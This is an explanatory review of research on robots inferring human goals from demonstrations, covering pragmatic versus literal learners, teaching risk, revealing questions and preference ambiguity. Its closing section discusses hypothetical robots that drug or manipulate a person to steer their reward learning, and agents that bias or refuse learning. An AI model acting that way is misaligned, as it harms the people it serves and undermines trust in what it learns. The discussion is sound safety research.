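They also point to an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012) where interpretation mattered more. An experimenter put a magnetic block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds then tried harder to pick up paperclips with other, non-magnetic blocks if the experimenter had first said "Look, watch this" than if he had placed the block without comment. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

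### Which mistake is worse

A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach can make two mistakes. A literal robot may fail to appreciate a lesson, and a pragmatic robot may see a lesson where there was none. Milli and Dragan prove a result about this that holds in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot, and U the payoff of a pair. Three inequalities rank the four possible pairs from best to worst, and each takes one line to prove:

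1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with her.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the proof defines a pedagogic human as one who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with her.

The first and third steps assume that the robot's model of each human is exactly right and that the robot responds perfectly to it. The second requires only that the human's attempts to teach, even if poor, don't leave the pair worse off than if she had ignored the robot. A person with mistaken ideas about how robots learn could fail to meet even this requirement.

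It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer, which is clearly right in the sense that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's. But a designer chooses only the robot. The first inequality favours the pragmatic robot when the human is pedagogic, and the third favours the literal robot when the human is literal. The ranking doesn't determine which difference is larger.

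The block game shows how this can turn out. Suppose that 20% of people want shape A, the robot knows this, and nobody makes mistakes. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% |

These figures fit the ranking, with a tie in the middle. If a share q of people teach, the pragmatic robot succeeds 60 + 40q per cent of the time, so it is the better choice if more than half of them teach. The cooking simulations of Malik and colleagues showed even less harm from wrongly assuming that a person is teaching. With a literal human who made no mistakes, the robot that expected an error-free teacher did slightly better than the robot that had planned for a literal human. Under the ranking, the wrong assumption can't do better than the right one, so the difference is presumably due to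 noise or approximation.

### Robots that learn from real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile walks from the 2016 experiment. Each robot started by assigning equal probability to all eight reward functions, watched a walk, and then guessed the most probable one. The literal robot assumed the walker was Boltzmann-rational, and the pragmatic robot assumed the walker was a teacher with the belief bonus.

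As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic robot even with the Show group, the people the pragmatic robot was designed for. The literal robot's lead wasn't statistically significant, so the safer reading is that the pragmatic robot had no detectable advantage with this group. As expected, the pragmatic robot did better when the researchers simulated teachers from the model, so the problem lies in how real teachers differ from the model.

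Some people in the Show group may not have been teaching. When Milli and Dragan compared the two models person by person, the literal model fit 89.7% of the Do group better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the Show group better. So about three in ten people who had been asked to teach, and offered money for it, behaved more like people who were only doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a Show group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

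They also tried a model in which everyone mixes the two styles. At each step, the person acts pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. For the Show group as a whole, the best value of α was 0.5, but even 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than 0 or 1. This may be because a pure model gives almost no probability to some of the steps people take, and a few such steps can determine how well it fits. If one model gives a step a probability of one in a million and the other gives it 1/2, a mixture with only 1% of the second model gives it about 1 in 200.

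The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time with simulated teachers who all had an α of 0.5, but only 90% of the time with the α values estimated for each individual. Those estimates were somewhat bimodal, so the average of 0.5 describes relatively few people. Someone who teaches on half her steps still teaches the robot something in every walk, while someone whose α is close to 0 teaches it almost nothing. A pragmatic robot then wrongly infers that the second person is avoiding safe colours that she had no reason to visit.

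Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain their result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would beat the literal one, but it didn't with the real walks. They conclude that people depart from the model in other, unknown ways, which the literal robot handles better.

That conclusion rests on one task, about 30 teachers, and one set of parameters. Milli and Dragan took the parameters from the 2018 study, where Ho and colleagues had chosen them to make simulated walks resemble human ones. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues ran their own literal and pragmatic observers on the same walks. They report that human learners gained slightly from believing that the walk was a lesson, and that this agrees with their simulations. So their pragmatic observer apparently did slightly better on the data where Milli and Dragan's did slightly worse. The scoring differed, since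 Ho and colleagues measured the probability that the observer gave to the truth about each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if it was right about all three. The models' settings may also have differed.

The human learners don't show the pattern in the ranking either. If they did, believing that a walk was a lesson should have helped them with Show walks and hurt them with Do walks. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in the belief's effect between Show and Do walks (p = 0.52), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference. People who weren't told that the walk was a lesson may also have suspected that it was.

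### Predicting people and inferring their goals

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot's guesses by having it assume the mixture model of people. This model predicted the walks much better, but the guesses didn't improve. In their introduction, they describe the approach as estimating how pedagogic each person is, but they gave the robot the same α for everybody in the test they report. The test therefore doesn't show what a robot could gain by distinguishing teachers from non-teachers.

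They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish the same two uses. A forward model predicts what people will do given their goals, and an inverse model infers their goals from what they do. The proof is surprising because a robot usually builds its inverse model from a forward one, so improving the forward model would seem to improve the inverse model too.

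The proof is an example with two goals, three kinds of behaviour and nine observations. In terms of tiles, suppose a robot has watched nine walks and later learned whether orange was safe in each:

| Walk | Orange safe | Orange dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Across the orange tiles | 2 | 0 |
| Along the white tiles | 1 | 2 |
| A wide detour | 0 | 4 |

The first model matches these frequencies exactly. If orange is safe, it gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 to the three walks, and if orange is dangerous, it gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The second model is the same when orange is safe, but when orange is dangerous it swaps the last two numbers, so that the white tiles get 2/3 and the detour 1/3. The probabilities that the models give to all nine walks are

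$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^6\left(\tfrac13\right)^3 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac23\right)^4\left(\tfrac13\right)^5,$$

so the first model predicts the walks four times as well.

Now the robot has to infer from each walk whether orange was safe, starting from even odds. Both models get the orange walks and the detours right with certainty, so only the three walks along the white tiles matter. The first model gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, while the second gives 1/3 to safe and 2/3 to dangerous. Orange was safe in one of these walks and dangerous in two, so the probabilities that the models give to the truth are

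$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = \tfrac18 = 0.125 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148.$$

The model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2, which would reverse the conclusion.)

However, the example depends on the robot's prior. Orange was dangerous in six of the nine walks, but the robot starts from even odds, and the second model's mistake happens to compensate for this. If the robot started with a 2/3 probability that orange was dangerous, the first model would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and the second only 16/125 (0.128). In the tile experiment, everyone played all eight reward functions once, so a uniform prior was correct, and this mechanism can't explain the pragmatic robot's disappointing results there.

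Even with a correct prior, a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring their goals, because inference depends on how the probability of an action changes from one goal to another. Suppose that orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that people choose an orange tile over a white one 60% of the time if orange is safe and 40% if it is dangerous. Half of them also wander in a circle on the white tiles, whatever the goal. One model has the correct probabilities for colour choices but puts the probability of wandering at only 1%. It predicts the walks badly, but it is wrong by the same factor under both goals, so the error cancels in Bayes' rule and the robot's inferences are correct. Another model has the correct probability of wandering but gives each colour a 50% chance under either goal. It predicts the walks much better, but the robot can't use it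 to learn anything about the goal.

This matters more as predictive models improve. Ho and Griffiths describe a neural network that was trained on people's choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and predicted choices better than any existing psychological theory. A designer who used such a model to infer goals would still have to test it on people whose goals are known.

### Accuracy or control

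Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might make robots easier for people to teach rather than more pragmatic, and that simpler robots may be better for this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to human cues, no matter how accurate its model is, and so gives people more control over the outcome.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Milli and Dragan ask how often the robot ends up with the right goal, given how people actually behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether a person could get the robot to pursue any goal she chose. The table for the block game gives some support to both. The pragmatic robot serves the literal human worse than the literal robot does, but a person who wants shape A can't get it from the literal robot whatever she does, because of that robot's inference ceiling.

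Control is more valuable to someone who uses the robot repeatedly. Suppose she wants B, puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot, and watches a pragmatic robot complete A. Next time, she can put her block on top. A person who wants A from a literal robot can't learn a better move from its mistake, because no other move would have worked. So Milli and Dragan's advice seems stronger for a first encounter and the reply for long use, though neither paper tests this.

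The reply is also weaker for a task like the tile game, where the person makes many moves. If she keeps stepping on orange, a literal robot becomes nearly certain that orange is safe. If she keeps choosing white when purple would be just as quick, the odds that purple is dangerous roughly double each time, provided the robot expects few mistakes. She can therefore teach it any of the eight reward functions if she takes enough steps, and the advantage of a pragmatic robot is mostly that it needs fewer. The theorem of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac doesn't cover this game, because four possible moves are too few for each of the eight goals to have its own.

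### An experiment that could decide it

The existing data can't settle the matter because the teachers in the tile experiments believed they were teaching another person and never saw how the learner responded. Milli and Dragan's robots learned from recordings. The cooking pilot used live robots, but it had only 12 participants, who knew which robot expected to be taught. *Show or Tell?* (2020) studied people in a cooperative teaching game, comparing language with demonstration when teacher and learner perceive different things. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. This is relevant to robots, whose sensors may miss things that a person takes for granted, but it doesn't show how a robot should interpret a demonstration.

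A better test would randomly assign people to a literal or a pragmatic robot without telling them which. Some would hear only what the task was, and others would also hear that the robot was learning from them. Everyone would watch the robot act on its guess, and would play enough rounds to adapt to it. The researchers would fix both robots' models beforehand, using data from other people.

The main measure should be the reward the pair earns, since a robot may never need to step on a colour it has misjudged. To measure control, the researchers could assign some goals to which the robot initially assigns a low probability and count how often people succeed in communicating them. The experiment would also have to be larger than the earlier ones. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one with reasonable reliability takes about 200 independent trials per robot, and more if each person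 contributes several.

A third robot could judge whether the person was teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues simulated such an observer, unsure of both the reward function and whether the walker meant to inform it. It learned more from the Show walks than from the Do walks, but its belief that the walker was trying to be informative was only 0.09 higher on average for the Show group. One walk apparently gives little evidence of whether someone is teaching, and a robot that worked with the same person for many rounds might judge better.

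If the literal robot earned more reward throughout, even with people who were trying to teach, Milli and Dragan's conclusion would hold beyond one set of recordings. If the pragmatic robot started behind and overtook it as people adapted, the extra control would be worth the early mistakes. The group that heard nothing about a learner would matter most for ordinary products, because it would show how many people teach a robot without being asked.

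## When human and robot misjudge each other

The teachers in the tile experiments thought they were teaching another person, so they could assume that the learner saw the same colours they did. A robot may see much less than its user realises. The user may also be wrong about what the robot already believes or how it interprets her signals. And the robot may not know how she turns her goals into actions, although most of the models so far assume that it does.

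### A learner that sees less than the teacher

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that can't observe everything the reward depends on. In its example, a walker starts on a random square in a row of five and must move left or right at every step. From left to right, the squares give −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points per step. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two squares, which averages 0.75 points per step in the long run.

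The learner can sense only the middle square and looks for a policy that visits it as often and as early as the teacher does. Besides the teacher's own policy, the only simple policy that fits is its mirror image, which ends up at the left-hand end and earns −0.75 points per step. A teacher who knows about the sensor can limit the possible loss by alternating between the middle square and its right-hand neighbour. The learner then earns either 0.25 or −0.25 points per step, so the optimal demonstration is not the safest one. But if the learner is equally likely to pick either policy, it averages 0 points per step after either demonstration, and the cautious one only narrows the range of outcomes.

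Haug and colleagues measure the problem by the *teaching risk*. Let w* be the true weights of the features, scaled to length 1, and let A be the matrix that turns the true features into the ones the learner observes. The risk is

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \lVert v\rVert \le 1} \langle w^*, v\rangle .$$

Here v is a change in the features that the learner can't detect, and the risk ρ is the most that such a change, of size at most 1, can alter the true reward. A risk of 0 means that the learner can detect everything relevant to the reward. In the example the risk is 1, the maximum, because the only square the learner can sense has no reward. Adding a second sensor for the right-hand end would lower the risk to 0.77, and a third for the left-hand end would lower it to 0.45. Replacing those two added sensors with one that registered +1 at the right-hand end and −1 at the left would also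 give 0.45.

If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features it observes, it loses at most ρ times the largest possible distance between two policies' feature totals. In simulations, learners often lost much less than this, especially when later rewards counted nearly as much as immediate ones, because then a learner only has to find some rewarding place eventually.

Missing features also make a good teacher look incompetent. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that whenever the risk is above 0, an optimal demonstration looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. If the middle square were good, the teacher should have stayed near it, and if it were bad, she shouldn't have crossed it on her way from the left. A robot that fitted β to her behaviour might wrongly infer that she makes many mistakes, because its sensors miss the features that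 explain her choices.

Their remedy is for the teacher to add features, which for a robot could mean installing sensors. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the available feature that lowers the risk most. On simulated 20 × 20 grids with 70 candidate features, it did significantly better than picking features at random. A method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature did slightly better still, but it was far slower and required knowing the learner's algorithm. Both methods require the teacher to know exactly what the learner can see, which most users don't know.

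A user can also be wrong about the robot's prior. In the drinks game, a robot that started with a 10% belief in tea and treated the word "tiv" as weak evidence for it had to hear the word eleven times before it would bring tea. If the user thinks the robot starts at 20%, she will stop after seven, when its belief is only 31%, and it will bring coffee. She may do even worse if she is wrong about how the robot updates. A robot that counted repetitions as a single word would stay at 12% however often she said "tiv". She could avoid both mistakes if she could see the robot's belief, and a CIRL solution tacitly assumes that she can work it out.

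### Robots that show what they have learned

A robot could reveal its belief through the questions it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot arm learning to put away dishes. It shows a person two ways of moving and asks which she prefers. It already knows that she wants the dishes stacked, but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. If asked this, she will probably think the robot is still unsure about stacking.

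In their model, the person expects the options in a question to resemble what the robot has learned. Let z contain the mean and standard deviation of each feature, such as carrying height, across the behaviours the robot currently considers best. Let $(\mu_Q, \sigma_Q)$ contain the same statistics for the options in question Q. Then

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\big(-\lVert(\mu_Q,\sigma_Q) - z\rVert^2\big).$$

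Suppose the robot can ask only two kinds of question. In the first, both options stack the dishes. In the second, one option stacks them and the other leaves them one unit away. The person starts at even odds between a robot that knows where the dishes go (mean distance 0, standard deviation 0) and one that doesn't (0.5 and 0.5). Her confidence that the robot knows rises to 82% after three questions of the first kind, but falls to 18% after three of the second.

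The robot chooses the question with the highest value of

$$\text{expected information about } \theta \;+\; \lambda \times \text{the person's belief in the true } z.$$

As the robot learns more about θ, it has less to gain from the first term. Habibian and colleagues prove that its questions therefore tend towards purely revealing ones, provided the person always answers in line with her preferences.

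They first tested whether people can interpret such questions. Fifty online participants watched a robot arm ask sets of three questions, then rated how well it understood each of three preferences. The robot was unsure about one or two of them, and participants correctly rated it as less certain about those (p < 0.001). Another 50 participants did equally well whether each question revealed everything at once or one preference at a time (p = 0.66). All the questions were designed to be revealing, so these studies don't show how badly people misread ordinary ones.

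The first comparison with ordinary questions used 100 simulated people. They learned no more about the robot from purely informative questions than from random ones. Questions chosen by the combined method revealed as much about the robot as purely revealing questions did, and the robot learned from them as quickly as from purely informative ones. This test is partly circular, because the simulated people interpreted questions with the same model that the robot used to choose them.

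The studies with a real robot avoid this circularity, though they were small. In the first, ten people taught a robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task from each of two robots. They found the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (all p < 0.01). The difference they perceived in how well the two robots learned was not significant (p = 0.23), but with only ten people, this doesn't prove that the robots learned equally well. The tests are reported with 78 degrees of freedom, so they seem to treat several answers from the same person as independent, which would make the p-values too small.

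Ten new participants then did two further tasks. In one, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the informative robot, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences. After twelve from the combined robot, they recognised that it had learned two of them but not the cup (p < 0.001). In the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions, but participants stopped after about six with the combined robot and answered all twelve with the informative robot.

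People's inferences from a question also depend on why they think the robot is asking it. Someone who knew that the robot was choosing the questions that would teach it most wouldn't infer that it was unsure about stacking. The experimenters didn't tell participants which robot they had. A short explanation might have helped participants interpret the informative robot, but the experimenters didn't test one.

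### Behaviour with opposite explanations

Even a human who understands the robot perfectly may be hard for the robot to understand. Earlier sections mostly assumed a known decision process, which already leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the process that turns a reward function R into behaviour a *planner*, p, and write the resulting policy as

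$$\pi = p(R).$$

The robot observes the person's policy π but must infer both their planner p and their reward function R. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. So even if the robot could predict exactly what the person would do in every situation, it could not rule out any reward function.

The person who always walks to the bench may be rational and value the bench at 4 points. Or she may be perfectly anti-rational and value it at −4, in which case she always does what a rational person with the opposite reward would do. Both explanations predict the same behavior in every environment, so moving her to new ones, as Amin and Singh proposed, doesn't help tell them apart. A robot that believed the second explanation would try to keep her away from the bench.

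The same ambiguity appears in a single Boltzmann-rational choice, because changing the sign of both β and the values leaves every probability unchanged. The models in earlier sections avoid this only by assuming that β is positive.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out anti-rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so the two pairs are about equally complex. Some useless explanations may even be simpler than the true one. For example, a greedy planner, which considers only the next action, would produce π if the person got 1 point for each action that matched π. Given a program for π, this explanation takes only a few more instructions to write. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because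 it has to generate π.

A realistic account of the person, by contrast, would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that these details make the realistic account more complex than the useless ones. Their supporting arguments are qualitative, for example that people and cultures disagree about what is rational. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation was a single symbol. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

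Their poker example shows that the ambiguity can arise even when nobody is anti-rational. Bob could beat Alice's hand only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the probabilities, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is trying to charm him, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her reward in the second case is the negative of her reward in the first. Her behaviour in other hands might distinguish the two explanations, but only with further assumptions about how she thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observations alone can't justify them.

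A robot can sometimes learn more from an irrational human than from a rational one, if it knows how she is irrational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always walks away from a hole, whatever the rewards beyond it are worth. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the robot can tell which reward is larger. *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* similarly reports that in some small examples, a robot infers preferences better from someone who is still learning the task, if it models her as learning.

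### When the robot doesn't know which convention she expects

None of these papers extends the ambiguity to communication, so what follows is an inference from their results. Suppose a person in the drinks game says "tiv". She may want tea and expect "tiv" to bring tea, or she may want coffee and expect "tiv" to bring coffee. She has reasoned perfectly in both cases, so her model of the robot is another unknown, alongside her goal and her decision process.

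Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants tea, and c its belief that she expects "tiv" to bring tea. If these are independent, then after hearing "tiv", it believes that she wants tea with probability

$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)(1-c)}.$$

When c is 1/2, this equals b, and the robot learns nothing about the drink. If the person may also be anti-rational, there are three facts to consider: whether she wants tea or coffee, which of the two conventions she expects, and whether she chooses the best word or the worst. A rational person who wants tea and expects "tiv" to bring it says "tiv", and she would still say it if any two of these facts were changed. Four of the eight combinations therefore lead to the same word.

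If she wants the same drink throughout, repeating the word doesn't help the robot tell the two conventions apart. If her wishes vary from day to day, the robot can learn from how often she uses each word, as long as it knows what she usually wants. Suppose she wants tea on 80% of days, and the robot knows this and knows that she is rational. She then says "tiv" on 80% of days under the first convention and 20% under the second. Each "tiv" multiplies the odds of the first convention by 4, and each "kov" divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the robot needs about seven words on average to get past 99 to 1. If she wanted the two drinks equally often, both words would be equally common under either convention, and listening longer wouldn't help the robot learn which one she uses.

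### What could break the symmetry

Other evidence or assumptions may separate the explanations, but most work on only one of the two ambiguities:

| Evidence or assumption | Is she rational or anti-rational? | If she is rational, which convention does she expect? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words about one goal | Doesn't show | Doesn't show |
| An action with its own reward | Doesn't show | Shows, if the reward is large enough |
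| A correction she makes herself | Doesn't show | Shows |
| A task whose goal the robot knows | Shows | Shows |
| An assumption that she is competent | Settles it | Doesn't settle it |

For an action to reveal a person's goal reliably, its own reward has to outweigh whatever she expects to gain through the robot. In the office-supplies game it doesn't. Suppose θ is 0.2, so she prefers staples, but she expects the backwards convention. She then expects two paperclips to bring her 90 staples, for a total of 72.4 points, and two staples to bring her 90 paperclips, for a total of 19.6. She makes paperclips, even though she likes them less than staples. If the robot could add only one item, she would make staples, because they would earn 1.8 points in total rather than 1.2. The robot can therefore learn most reliably from what she does when she thinks it won't respond. Charging her a fee for one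 of the words wouldn't help if she paid the same fee under both goals, because paying it would show that she expected the word to affect the robot, but not how.

A correction works for the same reason. Suppose c is 1/2 and both drinks are equally likely. The robot hears "tiv", brings tea, and sees whether she drinks it or pours it away and makes coffee. If she gets this choice right 95% of the time and she drinks the tea, the robot can be 95% sure that she wanted it and that "tiv" was her word for it. If she keeps using the word that way, the evidence also helps the robot interpret her next request. A spoken "no" would be less useful if the robot didn't already know what she meant by it. Neither kind of evidence rules out anti-rationality, because an anti-rational person would pour away the drink she wanted.

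*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) studies the last two rows of the table for demonstrations. Its starting example is a student who begins a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A robot that expects only random mistakes can't tell that she underestimated the work. A robot that attributes her behaviour to a taste for immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so she can write it again.

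Their first method uses tasks with known rewards. A neural network learns to imitate how the person plans in these tasks. The robot then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce her behaviour in other tasks. This assumes that she plans the same way in similar enough tasks. In the drinks game, the robot could hand her a guest's written order for tea and note which word she uses. If she says "tiv", the robot can take "tiv" to mean tea in future, even if it hasn't worked out whether she is rational. If the convention is reversed and she chooses anti-rationally, the two reversals will cancel out again next time. But someone has to decide that she wants to pass on the guest's order, which is another normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

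In the second method, no rewards are known, so the robot learns the planner and the rewards together, but biases the planner towards optimal behaviour. Without this bias, it couldn't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its negative. But in the drinks game, assuming competence doesn't identify the convention, since a competent person may expect either one. The robot would also have to assume that she understood how it interpreted her words, but the dish-stacking study suggests that people often misjudge a robot.

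Shah and colleagues tried both methods on simulated agents that navigated small maps. The agents had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network was a much less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit, even when the robot knew some of the rewards. They conclude that robots will need a compromise between learning biases from data and using what psychologists already know about them.

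### A robot that influences what it learns from

A robot that acts while it learns can also change the human behaviour it learns from. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that this gives a CIRL robot a reason to manipulate people. If it can make the human confirm an easy goal, it can collect plenty of reward by achieving it.

A commenter called jessicata replied that CIRL treats the true goal as a historical fact that the robot can't change. In her example, the robot assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Taking it is worth 5 points if the person likes it and −5 if not, and either way the person reports their taste correctly 80% of the time. Giving them heroin is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 points on average, and not giving it is worth 0. The robot would learn just as much from the person's answer whether or not it gave them heroin,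 so it doesn't.

Paul Christiano pointed out that a Bayesian robot can't expect to move its own belief in a chosen direction, as long as its model treats the person's values as fixed before it first acted. In the example, the robot assigns a 44% chance to her saying that she likes heroin, which would raise its belief to 73%, and a 56% chance to her saying the opposite, which would lower it to 14%. The weighted average is 40%, the belief it started with. Christiano said that he couldn't construct any Bayesian robot that behaved as Armstrong feared. To get that behavior, a designer would have to specify the robot's conclusions directly instead of deriving them from a model, or let the person's values depend on what the robot did.

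This reply seems right about deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't make the robot safe. Suppose the person takes heroin for some other reason and, once addicted, always says she likes it. The robot doesn't know that the drug affects her answers, so its belief rises to 73%. It now calculates that another dose is worth 2.3 points on average, so it gives her one.

Armstrong answered with a robot that correctly predicts the addiction but assumes that people are always rational. It predicts that she will ask for more heroin if and only if it forces some on her. It can explain both predictions by supposing that she likes heroin if someone has forced it on her. Jessicata suspected that he was using two inconsistent models, one to predict what people do and another to infer their values, and pointed out that nobody in the CIRL literature had proposed this. He denied that they were inconsistent,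 since the strange goal fits both. Christiano still thought it unusual to separate them. Armstrong's robot acts on a false belief that it already held, rather than changing its belief by forcing heroin on her. The error is therefore in its model of people, though the result for her is the same.

In a later post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong put this more formally. The robot's first action may be manipulative, for instance a trick or a drug. If it is, the human pursues one reward from then on, and if it isn't, she pursues another. If rewards may depend on the whole history, a single *compound reward* fits both kinds of behaviour. The robot can then treat the compound reward as her true goal and appear only to be learning about it. In practice, its first action determines which half applies, so it chooses the half it expects to yield more reward.

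The robot's choice may even depend on something that the human's behaviour can't reveal. Suppose the robot could earn 10 points by leaving her alone and 4 by drugging her. Her policy would still be optimal if the second half of the compound reward counted for three times as much, but drugging her would then earn 12 points, and the robot would do it. To scale the two halves so that neither was more attractive, designers would first have to say which rewards were compound, and Armstrong shows that an ordinary reward can be rewritten as a mixture of two compound ones.

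One reader of that post suggested that the game was too simple. Both players in CIRL can see the whole state of the world, so the game doesn't include a state of mind that the robot can affect but can't see. Adding one would let a designer represent manipulation. A separate comment addressed another of Armstrong's objections, that CIRL assumes people know their own values and are either rational or noisy in one specific way. The commenter agreed but considered such failings minor, because a robot can't be expected to know what a person wants if she can't work it out herself. Armstrong replied that the problem is fundamental.

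Related problems arise outside CIRL. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues found that an agent that optimises its reward function while learning it may deliberately push the learning in one direction or refuse to learn.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a way to detect such interference. A robot's action *overrides* a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. They admit that this definition has no natural zero. If she is imperfectly rational and the robot could make her more rational, leaving her alone also counts as an override. By this standard, the robot that serves her goal best would take control away from her. The formalism as it stands gives no value to her making her own decisions.

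The human might still protect herself by signalling early. In the game from *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, her first move has no other purpose, and Armstrong suggests that she could use such a move to say which of the two rewards should count. She would have to know that the robot might manipulate her and have enough signals to express the difference. The game would also have to let her go first, because she and the robot make their first moves at the same time, and the robot would need her message before it acted.
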